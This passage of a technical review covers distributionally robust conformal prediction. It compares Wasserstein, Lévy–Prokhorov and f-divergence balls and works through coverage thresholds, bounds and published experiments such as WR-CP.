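| All just above 2.303 | 2.50 |
| Exponential tail | 3.01 |
| 0.1% at 2.303 and 9.9% at 100 | 22.3 |

In the last case, 9.9% of the scores are already far away, so the adversary can use the whole budget on the remaining 0.1%. The worst-case quantile is very sensitive to this fraction. If the fraction were 0.2%, the quantile would be 12.3. A sample of 999 scores would contain about one such score at 0.1% and about two at 0.2%, which is too small a difference to tell the two cases apart.

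The rank argument behind conformal prediction controls F at one chosen calibration score. This is enough for an LP ball, where the worst-case coverage is F(q − ε) − ρ, but it gives no information about the shape of the tail. In a 2025 MIT thesis, Wang characterizes the worst-case quantile for W₂ balls but reports that it is intractable because it depends on the shape of the score's CDF.

A related problem does have a closed-form solution. Quantile regression estimates a quantile by minimizing the check loss, which penalizes errors in one direction more than in the other. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, derive a formula for the worst-case value of this loss over a W_p ball. But the threshold that minimizes the worst-case loss is generally not the worst-case quantile. When p = 1, β is at least one half and the scores have no upper limit,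 the ball adds the same constant, βr, to the loss at every threshold, so minimizing the worst-case loss gives the ordinary threshold of 2.303, with no protection against distribution shift.

### An LP ball around the Wasserstein ball

Markov's inequality gives a simple rule that works for any score distribution. Take any Q in the W_p ball and the best coupling of P and Q. The average of distanceᵖ is at most r^p. If more than a fraction (r/ε)^p of the mass moved farther than ε, this part alone would push the average above r^p. So the W_p ball lies inside the LP ball with local radius ε and global radius

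ρ = (r/ε)^p,

and this holds for every ε > 0. The LP rule from the previous section then applies with these two radii.

The user can choose ε freely. A small ε makes ρ large, which moves the threshold to a higher quantile, and a large ε adds more to the score at that quantile. For exponential scores with β = 0.9, p = 1 and r = 0.02, the threshold is

−ln(0.1 − 0.02/ε) + ε.

It is lowest at ε ≈ 0.56, which gives ρ ≈ 0.036 and a threshold of about 3.30, compared with the exact 3.01. The tail-mean limit, which requires knowing the tail mean, is 3.50.

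| Ball | Exact threshold | LP threshold | Best ε | ρ | Tail-mean limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁, r = 0.02 | 3.01 | 3.30 | 0.56 | 0.036 | 3.50 |
| W₁, r = 0.2 | 5.25 | 6.35 | 2.73 | 0.073 | 5.30 |
| W₂, r = 0.02 | 2.54 | 2.61 | 0.21 | 0.009 | 3.37 |
| W₂, r = 0.2 | 3.46 | 3.80 | 1.07 | 0.035 | 3.94 |

The LP threshold is too high because the LP ball lets the adversary raise every score by ε and move a fraction ρ of the probability mass anywhere. In the Wasserstein ball, either change alone could reach the radius.

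The threshold is finite only if ρ is below α, so ε must be larger than r/α^(1/p), which is 0.2 in the first row. As with any pair of LP radii, the user has to fix ε before looking at the calibration scores, but can use data not involved in the calibration, such as scores from a separate validation set, to choose it.

### Solving the equation with the observed scores

Another approach is to center the ball on the observed data instead of P and enlarge it to allow for sampling error. Iutzeler and Mazoyer (2025), in *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this with a W₂ ball. Their theorem guarantees that the miss rate stays below α for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, if the radius is at least the size of the shift plus a margin that makes the ball large enough to contain the calibration distribution.

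They obtain an explicit formula for the worst-case miss rate in regression with absolute errors when only the labels can move. In the worst case, most of the data stay unchanged, and the errors closest to the threshold move just past it. Finding the threshold at which this miss rate equals α is equivalent to solving this section's equation with p = 2 and the observed errors.

Iutzeler and Mazoyer acknowledge that the margin for sampling error depends on unknown constants, so a user can't compute it. With n examples in d dimensions, it also shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so halving it for ten-dimensional data takes about a thousand times as many examples. But whether the ball contains the calibration distribution doesn't depend on the model, so the user can fit the model and set the threshold on the same data, whereas split conformal prediction requires separate data for these steps.

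The experiments replaced the margin with a multiple of 1/√n that worked well in practice. They used simulated regression data with five inputs and 250 calibration examples, with a target of 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. Over 100 runs without a shift, the intervals were shorter than those from the Hoeffding and Bernstein rules and still met the target. The comparison did not include the sharper exact Beta rule.

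To simulate a shift, they added Gaussian noise to the test inputs, with a mean of 0.25 in one coordinate and a standard deviation of 0.25 in all five. They give the distance as 0.612. This is the root-mean-square length of the noise, which corresponds to one particular coupling, so it is only an upper bound on the W₂ distance. Adding the sampling margin of 0.894 gives a recommended radius of 1.506. A radius of 0.5 gave too little coverage even without the shift, 1.0 was enough before the shift but not after it, and 2.0 was enough after it. The Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals also gave enough coverage after the shift, although this was not guaranteed.

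The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence for the recommended radius. The margin of 0.894 comes from the formula that assumes only labels move, whereas the simulation moved only inputs. The effect of an input shift on the errors depends on the model's slope, which is not included in the radius of 1.506.

Working with the scores instead of the data avoids the dependence on dimension. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the CDF of n observed scores exceeds F by at most δ = √(ln 20/(2n)) everywhere, with probability at least 95%. Each F⁻¹(u) is then no higher than the (u+δ)-quantile of the observed scores. Putting these higher values into the equation understates how far the adversary must move the scores to reach t, so the solution is at least as high as the true one. After a change of variable, this amounts to solving the equation for the observed scores with β + δ in place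 of β.

For at least 95% of calibration sets, this threshold gives coverage of at least β under every distribution in the W_p ball, whatever the tail. It is finite whenever δ is below α. With 999 exponential scores, β = 0.9 and a W₁ radius of 0.02, it is about 3.7, while the LP rule with ε = 0.56, combined with the exact Beta calculation for the same 95%, gives about 3.5. With 99,999 scores, this threshold falls to about 3.06 and the LP threshold to about 3.32. The LP rule is thus the better choice for small samples, but its threshold never gets close to the exact one. Because the tail is unknown, a valid threshold for W_p balls needs a more complicated rule than the one for LP balls.

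### Two ways to correct for sampling error

To make a threshold valid for most calibration sets, conformal prediction raises the rank, while distributionally robust optimization (DRO) adds a W_∞ radius r_n to the ordinary sample quantile. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares the two methods. The DRO method works because W_∞ is the largest gap between two quantile functions, so if P is within r_n of the observed scores, no quantile of P can exceed the corresponding sample quantile by more than r_n. For a shift with a W_∞ radius of η, both methods add η to the threshold.

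The DRO guarantee requires a radius that the user can justify. If the scores lie in a bounded interval where their density is at least c, the paper shows that

r_n = (1/c) × √(ln 40/(2n))

is enough for 95% of calibration sets. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and n = 1,000, this is 0.043. But c is usually unknown, and for exponential scores no radius is enough, because a finite sample is always infinitely far in W_∞ from a distribution without an upper limit. The paper therefore tunes the radius in its experiments, which gives up the guarantee.

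With tuned radii, DRO gives about the same threshold as conformal prediction with the exact Beta rule, which needs no tuning. For 1,000 exponential scores and a target of 90% coverage in 95% of calibration sets, the average threshold was 2.48 for DRO and 2.47 for the Beta rule, which uses rank 916 here. The true quantile is 2.303. Comparing DRO with the Hoeffding rule, whose average conformal threshold was 2.80, can make DRO appear better. DRO's advantage is with very small samples, where it always gives a finite threshold. With ten exponential scores its average threshold was 3.75, but choosing the radius required knowing the distribution.

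On real data without a shift, the exact conformal rule did at least as well. These comparisons extend the ImageNet test from the previous section and keep its calibration size and targets:

- On ImageNet, where the exact rule gave 2.0 labels per set, a DRO radius of 0.02 gave 2.3. With a radius of 0.03, the threshold rose above 1 in 6% of the trials, and every prediction set then contained all 1,000 labels.
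- On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions with four options, a radius of 0.003 was enough to admit all four options in 16% of the trials. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.
- On nuScenes, a set of recorded vehicle trajectories, the score was the error in meters of a predicted position six seconds ahead. A DRO radius of 1 m gave a prediction region with a radius of 24.9 m, and the exact rule gave 24.8 m.

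Adding a constant does little harm when the score is a distance, but it can make the prediction sets useless when the score has a maximum.

The paper also runs tests under distribution shift. In one, the calibration images were clean and the test images had mild motion blur. In another, the calibration vehicles drove straight and the test vehicles turned. The target coverage was again 90%, and the table gives average coverage, the median number of labels and the radius of the prediction region.

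| Threshold | Coverage, blur | Labels | Coverage, turning | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.4% | 1.8 | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| W_∞, Hoeffding rule | 94.8% | 4.4 | 91.8% | 31.1 m |
| W_∞, DRO | 91.8% | 2.7 | 92.3% | 31.5 m |
| LP, average guarantee only | 90.7% | 2.5 | 90.5% | 30.2 m |
| LP, Hoeffding rule | 96.0% | 6.8 | 96.9% | 36.7 m |
| LP, DRO | 96.7% | 10.7 | 94.1% | 33.1 m |

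These results show how conservative the corrections are when the radii are about right, but not whether a user could have found those radii. For the blurred images, the paper chose the LP radii, ε = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02, so that the LP method with an average guarantee would reach 90% coverage at the mildest corruption, so its 90.7% is unsurprising. The combination of LP and DRO included all 1,000 labels in 34% of the trials.

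For the turning vehicles, the W_∞ radius of 8 m was too small to contain the shift. The 0.9-quantile of the error rose from 20.2 m to 29.7 m, and the W_∞ distance is at least as large as the change in any quantile, so it was at least 9.5 m. Coverage still exceeded 90% because the allowance for sampling error made up the difference. The paper also reports that all pairs of LP radii that just reached 90% coverage gave regions of 30 to 31 m. This was unavoidable because any threshold that covers 90% of the turning vehicles must be at least 29.7 m.

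## Which shifts do transport balls admit that f-divergence balls exclude, and the reverse?

An f-divergence between the test distribution Q and the calibration distribution P depends only on the density ratio dQ/dP, the factor by which each kind of data point becomes more or less common. It measures how Q reweights probability mass where P already places it. Transport distances measure how far the mass moves, so a shift can be very small by one measure and very large by the other.

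Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, compare Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and W₁ distance on three grayscale images: a photograph, a copy from a device that loses some contrast, and an image too dark to show much detail. Each image's histogram gives the share of pixels at each of 256 brightness levels. Measured from the low-contrast copy, the KL divergence is 5.05 for the original photograph and 2.33 for the dark image, so every KL ball around the copy that contains the original also contains the dark image. The W₁ distances are 30.7 brightness levels for the original and 84.0 for the dark image, so a W₁ ball of radius 50 around the copy contains the original but not the dark image. KL compares the shares level by level, so shuffling the 256 levels the same way in both histograms would not change its value.

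### Can an f-divergence ball contain new data points?

A distribution Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. KL and chi-square balls around P contain only such distributions, but some other f-divergence balls do not have this restriction. Papers on transport balls often attribute it to f-divergence balls in general. Aolaritei and colleagues call it a key limitation of f-divergences, and *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) calls avoiding it the crucial advantage of Wasserstein balls.

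How fast f grows determines whether an f-divergence ball can include distributions that put mass where P has none. Suppose Q puts mass m in a region where P has only a tiny mass δ. The density ratio there is t = m/δ, so the region adds δ × f(t) = m × f(t)/t to the divergence. As δ goes to zero, t goes to infinity, and the added divergence approaches m times the limit of f(t)/t. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* tabulates this limit for the common divergences. The last column below gives the total divergence when 99% of the test data follow P and 1% lie where P has no mass. From here on, chi-square has f(t) = (t − 1)², without the factor ½ used earlier, so its values are twice as large.

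| Divergence | f(t) | Limit of f(t)/t | 1% new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | infinite | infinite |
| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | infinite | infinite |
| TV | half the absolute value of t − 1 | ½ | 0.01 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 0.01 |
| Burg entropy | t − 1 − log t | 1 | 0.01 |

For TV, the new points contribute 0.005, and the matching loss of mass elsewhere contributes the other 0.005. Burg entropy behaves in the opposite way to KL, because it stays finite when new data points appear but is infinite if any kind of data point that P produces disappears completely. Gao and Kleywegt limit the claim to "some choices" of divergence and point out that a Burg ball lets the same amount of mass move to any region, however extreme.

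Aolaritei and colleagues' own results contradict the general claim that f-divergence balls contain only absolutely continuous distributions. They describe TV as a special case of an f-divergence, and their LP ball with ε = 0 is a TV ball, which includes distributions that are not absolutely continuous. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* lists the Hellinger distance among its examples but defines the divergence only for absolutely continuous distributions, so the claim holds there by definition. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* calls balls limited to such distributions "restricted" and treats absolute continuity as a separate constraint.

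*Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) states that the divergence is infinite whenever the two distributions have different supports (the regions where they have mass). This is wrong even for KL. If Q is P restricted to a region with half of P's mass and rescaled to total 1, the supports differ, but the KL divergence of Q from P is only ln 2, or about 0.69.

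Cauchois and colleagues assume that f(t)/t grows without limit, so every distribution in their balls is absolutely continuous with respect to the distribution at the center. This assumption excludes total variation, although their formula still holds for it.

### Four shifts and their distances

The following shifts show what each kind of ball makes cheap or expensive.

1. Recorded weights lie on a grid with steps of 0.1, and a software change adds 0.01 to all of them.
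2. Night photographs grow from 5% to 10% of a camera's images, while the night and day photographs themselves stay the same.
3. In 1% of cases, the camera returns a black frame, which never happened during calibration.
4. Night photographs grow from 5% to 50%.

For simplicity, let all night photographs be at the same distance D from all day photographs, with no distance within either group.

The first shift has infinite KL only because the old and new grids have no points in common. If each value instead follows a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, adding 0.01 hardly changes its density. But KL adds up over independent values, so raising all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 color image by 0.01 gives a KL divergence of 150,528 × 0.01²/2, or about 7.5.

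| Shift | TV | KL | Chi-square | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid values rise by 0.01 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.01 |
| One Gaussian value rises by 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 150,528 Gaussian values rise by 0.01 | 0.95 | 7.5 | 3.4 million | 0.01 |
| Night photographs, 5% to 10% | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.053 | D |
| 1% black frames | 0.01 | infinite | infinite | distance to a black frame |
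| Night photographs, 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.83 | 4.26 | D |

The W_∞ distance for the image uses the maximum norm. The TV column gives the global radius ρ that an LP ball needs when ε = 0, and the W_∞ column gives the local radius ε that it needs when ρ = 0.

An LP ball contains the shifts in the first three rows with ε = 0.01 and the black frames with ρ = 0.01. A KL ball can contain the Gaussian image shift, but the required radius of 7.5 makes it useless, because a finite threshold for 90% coverage would require more than 10³⁴ calibration scores. When the share of night photographs grows, however, the W_∞ radius must span the whole distance between day and night photographs, while the density ratio for night photographs is only 2 in the second shift and 10 in the fourth.

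### The chi-square correction

Let A be the event that the score exceeds a threshold q, and let a = P(A) be the miss rate before the shift. Write L for the density ratio dQ/dP. Its average under P is 1, so the chi-square divergence, the average of (L − 1)², is the variance of L. Let c be the radius of the chi-square ball, and let 1_A equal 1 when A occurs and 0 otherwise. Then

Q(A) − a = E_P[(L − 1)(1_A − a)],

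where E_P is the average under P. The right side is the covariance of L and 1_A. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the product of their standard deviations, √c and √(a(1−a)). Hence

Q(A) ≤ a + √(c a(1−a)).

If the right side is at most 1, some distribution in the ball reaches it. This distribution multiplies the probability of all misses by one factor greater than 1 and the probability of all covered cases by another less than 1.

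For coverage of 1 − α, the right side must be at most α. Solving the quadratic equation gives the largest miss rate under P that the threshold may have:

a = [2α + c − √(c² + 4cα(1−α))] / (2(1+c)).

The worst-case quantile is the (1−a)-quantile of P. With α = 0.10 and c = 0.0526, the radius for the second shift, a is 0.05, so the threshold for exponential scores rises from 2.303 to 2.996. When c is small, the quantile level rises by about √(cα(1−α)), so even a radius of 0.0001 raises it from 90% to 90.3%.

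Cauchois and colleagues prove a similar result for any f that meets their growth condition. For any Q in the ball, we can replace the density ratio on the misses with its average there, and do the same on the covered cases. This leaves coverage unchanged and, because f is convex, cannot increase the divergence. The search for the worst distribution therefore involves only two outcomes, a miss and a covered case, whatever the score distribution.

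Their printed formula for f(t) = (t − 1)² has 2c where the derivation above gives c. It is the correct formula for ½(t − 1)². Using it with (t − 1)² protects against shifts up to twice the intended radius, so coverage still holds but the prediction sets are larger than necessary.

The threshold is S₍ₖ₎, the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−a)⌉. For a given calibration set, coverage under Q is at least g(F(S₍ₖ₎)), where F is the CDF of the scores under P and g(β) = β − √(cβ(1−β)), or 0 if that is negative. Because g is convex and never decreases, and F(S₍ₖ₎) averages at least k/(n+1), average coverage is at least g(k/(n+1)). For n = 999 and c = 0.0526, k is 950 instead of 900.

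### What each ball allows for rare events

An LP ball lets the probability of any event rise by ρ, including events that never happen under P. In a chi-square ball, the possible increase is √(c a(1−a)), which shrinks to zero as the event becomes rarer. The choice of ball therefore matters most when the target coverage is high. For the second shift, the two balls just large enough to contain it require these quantile levels:

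| Target coverage | LP ball, ε = 0 and ρ = 0.05 | Chi-square ball, c = 0.053 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| 90% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 95% | 100% | 98.1% |
| 99% | no finite threshold | 99.86% |

The levels agree at 90% because the night photographs grow to exactly 10%, and both balls must allow for a threshold that misses only this group. At 80% the LP ball gives the lower threshold, and above 90% the chi-square ball does.

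In the fourth shift, ρ would have to be 0.45, far above α = 0.10. For unbounded scores, an LP ball that contains this shift therefore gives an infinite threshold unless its local radius spans the distance between day and night. TV balls that contain the shift also give an infinite threshold, although TV is an f-divergence. The chi-square ball of radius 4.26 gives a finite threshold at the 99.78% level, which requires at least 445 calibration scores. This threshold is 6.10 in the exponential example.

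Even this level is much higher than the shift requires. The worst distribution in the chi-square ball makes misses about 45 times as common, but no photograph in the fourth shift becomes more than 10 times as common. If the user knows this limit, the miss rate can increase at most tenfold, so the 99% level is enough. A KL ball of radius 0.83 also contains the shift, but it requires a level of about 99.999% and more than 100,000 calibration scores, because t log t grows much more slowly than (t − 1)² when the ratio t is large.

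Ai and Ren (2025), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, note that KL and chi-square balls allow a coverage guarantee at any radius, while TV balls allow one only up to a limit. The paper gives this limit as ρ/2 ≤ α, but under its definition of TV the limit should be ρ ≤ α, which matches the LP formula.

### Scores above the old maximum

The chi-square correction raises only the quantile level, so its threshold cannot exceed the largest possible score under P. The LP correction also adds a distance to the quantile, which can take the threshold past that maximum.

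Suppose the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every test score is 0.2 higher. The test scores then lie between 0.2 and 1.2, so 90% coverage requires a threshold of 1.1. The LP ball with ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0 gives this threshold. A chi-square threshold is at most 1, whatever the radius, so it covers at most 80% of the test cases.

Exponential scores have no maximum, so a chi-square ball can contain the same rise of 0.2. The density ratio is e^0.2 for scores above 0.2 and zero below, which gives a chi-square divergence of e^0.2 − 1 ≈ 0.221. A chi-square ball of this radius requires a threshold of 3.66, compared with 2.503 for the W_∞ ball. If every score fell by 0.2 instead, some would be negative, which never happens under P, so KL and chi-square would be infinite even though coverage would improve.

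### Computing scores can make a divergence much smaller

Converting an LP ball on the data into one on the scores requires the Lipschitz constant k for the local radius, whereas a bound on an f-divergence between data distributions also holds for the scores, for any measurable score, however steep or discontinuous. The density ratio of the scores at a value s is the average of the data's density ratio over all points with score s. Since f is convex, f of that average is at most the average of f, so the divergence between the score distributions is no larger than the divergence between the data distributions.

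The choice of score determines how much the divergence shrinks. When every value in the Gaussian image rises by 0.01, the KL divergence between the image distributions is 7.5. The divergence between the score distributions is 0.00005 if the score is the value of one pixel, but still 7.5 if it is the average of all the pixel values, because averaging removes most of the noise and keeps the whole shift.

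Scores can also be absolutely continuous even when the data are not. The black frames are new as images, but their scores may fall within the range of the calibration scores. Suppose the black frames' scores are distributed like the highest 0.1% of calibration scores. The chi-square divergence between the score distributions is then about 0.10, and guaranteeing 90% coverage over a ball of this radius requires the 96.1% level. An LP ball with ρ = 0.01 requires only the 91% level. Cauchois and colleagues define their ball on the scores, so their guarantee covers this case.

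Transport distances can shrink too. Return to the fourth shift, and suppose that the scores of day photographs follow the standard exponential distribution and those of night photographs follow the same distribution raised by 1. The ordinary threshold is 2.39, which covers only 82.9% of cases after the shift. The following thresholds guarantee 90%:

| Ball or method | Radius | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
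| Exact quantile of the shifted scores | none | 2.92 |
| W_∞ ball on the scores | 0.60 | 2.98 |
| Chi-square ball on the scores | 0.34 | 4.02 |
| Chi-square ball on the data | 4.26 | 6.18 |
| TV ball on the data | 0.45 | infinite |

Day and night photographs are far apart as images, but their scores differ little. A transport ball on the scores is therefore small and nearly exact, and it beats both chi-square balls. But the user must know how the scores will shift to find the radius of 0.60. A user who knows only that night photographs may become ten times as common can bound the density ratio but can't usefully bound the transport distance.

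### When the population changes

Cauchois and colleagues' main argument for reweighting starts from a population made up of distinct groups. Prediction sets with the right coverage in every group keep it under any new mixture of those groups. Cauchois and colleagues expect rare groups to have higher scores than average, because training a model to minimize average error puts little weight on fitting them well. If so, coverage falls when such a group becomes more common.

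Calibration data also contain evidence about such shifts. The user can measure coverage on the night photographs to see what would happen if they became more common, but cannot do this for images unlike any in the data. To choose a radius, Cauchois and colleagues search the calibration data for regions that contain at least a fraction δ of the inputs and have low coverage, then make the ball large enough to restore coverage there. A shift to a region with a third of the mass has a TV distance of 2/3, which would make an LP ball with ε = 0 useless, but its chi-square divergence is only 2, which gives a finite threshold at the 99.5% level for 90% coverage.

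Their experiments suggest that the approach can work even when the shift is larger than the chosen radius. For the tests on the nine regression datasets, they set a chi-square radius of 0.01 and a coverage target of 95%. On five datasets, average coverage stayed above the target, while ordinary conformal prediction fell below it. The actual shifts had divergences of 0.02 to 0.05 on four of these five datasets and 3.65 on the fifth. Their method is designed for shifts that put more weight on the points the prediction sets miss. The simulated shifts followed the main direction of variation in the inputs and only partly targeted those points.

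They also tested natural shifts, using the newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% on CIFAR-10 with a target of 95%, and 80% on ImageNet with a target of 90%. The chi-square method gave higher coverage on both without substantially larger prediction sets. This is better evidence than the simulations, since nobody designed these shifts to be reweightings. It supports using the method to choose a safety margin, but it doesn't establish that the shifts were inside the balls.

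Ai and Ren argue that a ball on the joint distribution of inputs and labels can be too conservative, because unlabelled test inputs already show how the input distribution has changed. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs, then weights the calibration scores by the classifier's odds of "test", which are proportional to the density ratio. An f-divergence ball then covers only the change in the distribution of labels given the input. In the night-photograph example, that distribution stays the same, so with correct weights and a large calibration set, the threshold would be close to 2.92 without any ball. The method still requires the test input distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to the calibration input distribution, and the weights are hard to estimate when the inputs have many dimensions.

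### When the measurements change

Transport balls are better suited to shifts that change how the same cases look, such as when a sensor drifts, a lens gets dirty, or a new camera has slightly different colors. These shifts produce images that P would practically never generate, rather than making existing images more common. The density ratio may therefore be infinite or extremely large even when no pixel changes by more than 0.01.

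A transport radius is also easier to relate to a cause, such as a sensor's maximum error or a known share of wrong labels. Aolaritei and colleagues note that their simulated noise and label errors suggest natural values for ε and ρ. They had to find the chi-square ball's radius by trial and error, because it was not clear that such a ball would contain the shift at all.

Many real shifts, such as a new camera in a new location, involve both kinds of change, and the two corrections can be combined. If every score rises by at most ε and the distribution is then reweighted with chi-square divergence at most c, coverage at threshold q is at least g(F(q − ε)). The threshold that guarantees coverage 1 − α is therefore the (1−a)-quantile of P plus ε. For exponential scores with α = 0.10, ε = 0.2 and c = 0.0526, it is 2.996 + 0.2, or about 3.20.

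## How much coverage does ordinary conformal prediction lose at a given Wasserstein distance?

The corrections so far guard against every test distribution in a ball. Transport distances can also help a user bound, estimate or shrink the coverage gap for one particular test distribution while keeping the ordinary threshold, or something close to it. The user needs some evidence about that distribution, such as unlabelled test inputs or labelled data from similar sources.

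As before, the calibration scores have distribution P and CDF F. The test scores have distribution Q and CDF G, so a threshold q has a coverage gap of F(q) − G(q).

### A bound from the area between two curves

Suppose that the gap at q is g, and that the density of the calibration scores is at most L. Moving left from q by a distance x lowers F by at most Lx, while G cannot rise. At q − x, the two CDFs therefore still differ by at least g − Lx. So the region between the curves contains a triangle of height g and width g/L, whose area is g²/(2L). Since W₁ is the whole area between the CDFs,

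g ≤ √(2L × W₁).

If the shift raises coverage, the triangle lies to the right of q and the bound is the same. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) apply this inequality, which comes from a 2011 text by Nathan Ross, to conformal prediction in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*.

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bound is exact. The worst shift moves all scores within g below the threshold to just above it, which lowers coverage by g. These scores make up a fraction g of the total and move an average distance of g/2, so W₁ = g²/2.

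In the exponential example, L = 1 and a W₁ distance of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.20, or 20 percentage points, on the coverage loss. The largest possible loss at the 90% threshold is 7.0 points. Coverage falls most when the scores just below the threshold of 2.303 are moved just above it, and a distance of 0.02 is enough to move all those between about 1.77 and 2.303. These scores make up 7.0% of the total, so coverage falls to 83.0%.

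Most of the slack in the bound comes from setting L to the highest density anywhere. The exponential density is 1 at zero, but only 0.17 at 1.77 and 0.10 at the threshold. The triangle argument for a loss of coverage uses the density only in a short stretch below the threshold, so L = 0.17 is enough here and gives a bound of 8.2 points.

A given W₁ distance is also compatible with very different losses. All the figures below are in percentage points.

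| Exponential scores | W₁ = 0.02 | W₁ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the 90% threshold if every score rises equally | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| TV bound for that same rise | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| Worst loss at the 90% threshold | 7.0 | 25.9 |
| Worst loss at the 99% threshold | 2.6 | 11.5 |
| Square-root bound, any threshold | 20 | 63 |

When every score rises by the same amount, the TV bound is far better than the square-root bound. The square-root bound can be better when many scores move a tiny distance. For example, rounding every exponential score to the nearest 0.001 makes the TV distance 1 but W₁ 0.00025, so the square-root bound limits the coverage loss to 2.2 percentage points.

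The square-root bound is a poor basis for correcting a threshold. Using it to guarantee 90% coverage at W₁ = 0.02 would require a target of 110%, which is impossible, even though the exact worst-case quantile for the same ball was finite, at 3.01.

### Separating changes in the inputs from changes in the labels

Xu and colleagues use the bound mainly as a reason to make W₁ small during training. They distinguish covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, from concept shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs. Let M be the distribution of scores for test inputs whose labels still follow the calibration rule. The triangle inequality gives

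W₁(P, Q) ≤ W₁(P, M) + W₁(M, Q).

Only covariate shift contributes to W₁(P, M). Weighting each calibration score by the density ratio of its input turns P into M and removes this term. Concept shift causes W₁(M, Q), and reducing this distance requires a different model.

The paper then bounds the two terms by distances between the inputs and between the labels, each multiplied by a constant. The constant for the labels, η, is the largest ratio of a difference in scores to a difference in labels, over all pairs of inputs. It is infinite if the calibration rule gives one input the same label that the test rule gives another, and the model's errors on the two differ. That will happen in almost any real problem, so this version of the bound is useful for explaining where the gap comes from, but not for calculating its size.

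The triangle inequality also allows the two shifts to cancel. If new inputs raise all scores by 0.1 and a new labelling rule lowers them by 0.1, P and Q are the same, and correcting only for the inputs creates a distance of 0.1. Xu and colleagues saw this on traffic data from Seattle, where importance weighting increased the Wasserstein distance and made coverage worse.

### WR-CP: a Wasserstein penalty during training

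Wasserstein-regularized conformal prediction (WR-CP) is for regression with labelled data from several sources, such as road segments or regions. It assumes that the test distribution is a mixture of the source distributions in unknown proportions, so it doesn't need a known radius.

1. Estimate the density of the inputs in each source and in the calibration data, which come from all the sources together.
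2. For each source, weight the calibration scores to match that source's inputs, and compute the W₁ distance to the source's own scores.
3. Train the model to minimize its prediction error plus β times the sum of these distances. Repeat step 2 as the model changes.
4. At test time, estimate the density of the test inputs, weight the calibration scores accordingly, and use their (1−α)-quantile as the threshold.

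The penalty makes sense because the W₁ distance to a mixture is at most the weighted average of the distances to its components. If a model has a small distance for every source, it therefore has a small distance for every mixture of them. The last step needs a batch of test inputs but no test labels.

With exact density ratios and unlimited data, coverage is at least 1 − α − α_D, where α_D is the largest gap at the threshold on any single source. The labelled source data give an estimate of α_D, but in practice the density ratios are estimates too. The training penalty uses the calibration scores, so the model depends on the calibration data, and the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction does not apply even without a shift.

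Xu and colleagues tested WR-CP on six datasets: one on airfoil noise, three on traffic speeds and two on the spread of influenza-like illness. The airfoil data had three sources with artificial shifts between them, and the other datasets each had ten sources that differed naturally. The model was a small neural network.

Before using the penalty, they checked whether shifts with a larger W₁ distance also had a larger coverage gap. For each of six datasets, they ranked many test mixtures by their distance from the calibration scores and by their average coverage gap over targets from 10% to 90%. The rank correlation for W₁ was between 0.57 and 0.90, higher than for TV on five datasets and higher than for KL divergence on all six.

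Over the same range of targets, WR-CP had an average coverage gap of 3.2%, and its prediction sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method that protects against every mixture. This comparison favors WR-CP, because the worst-case method guarantees full coverage and WR-CP doesn't. When Xu and colleagues set both methods to the same guaranteed level, WR-CP's sets were 26.9% smaller on average, though they were about the same size on the Seattle data and larger on the airfoil data.

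WR-CP's prediction sets were always larger than those of ordinary conformal prediction. A model can lower the penalty by doing worse on the easier of two sources, since this brings their scores closer together. Importance weighting limits the damage by leaving less distance for the penalty to remove. At an 80% coverage target, a version without weights had a coverage gap of 2.3%, against 3.1% for WR-CP, but WR-CP's sets were 28% smaller.

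β controls how much accuracy the method gives up for steadier coverage. The experiments used a different value for each dataset, and often for each target, so a user who has to choose β without test labels may find the 3.2% hard to match. Density estimation is another obstacle. The method did worst on the airfoil data, which had five input features and only 500 calibration examples.

### The total coverage gap is a distance between ranks

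A single distance doesn't determine which threshold a shift will affect. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One shift moves the top 5% of scores down by 0.05, and another moves the top 4% to the bottom of the range. The TV distances are 0.05 and 0.04, while the W₁ distances are 0.0025 and 0.0384. At the 90% threshold, the first shift leaves coverage unchanged and the second raises it by 4 points, consistent with the second shift's larger W₁ distance. But at the 95% threshold, the first shift raises coverage more, by 5 points compared with 4.

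Correia and Louizos therefore study the total coverage gap, which is the average size of the gap over all values of α from 0 to 1. For evenly spread scores and a large calibration set it equals W₁, so it is 0.0025 and 0.0384 in the example. For other scores they prove that

total gap ≤ ∫ f(s) × |F(s) − G(s)| ds ≤ L × W₁,

where f is the density of the calibration scores and L is its maximum.

The integral has a simple meaning. Substituting u = F(s) turns it into

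∫₀¹ |u − h(u)| du, with h(u) = G(F⁻¹(u)).

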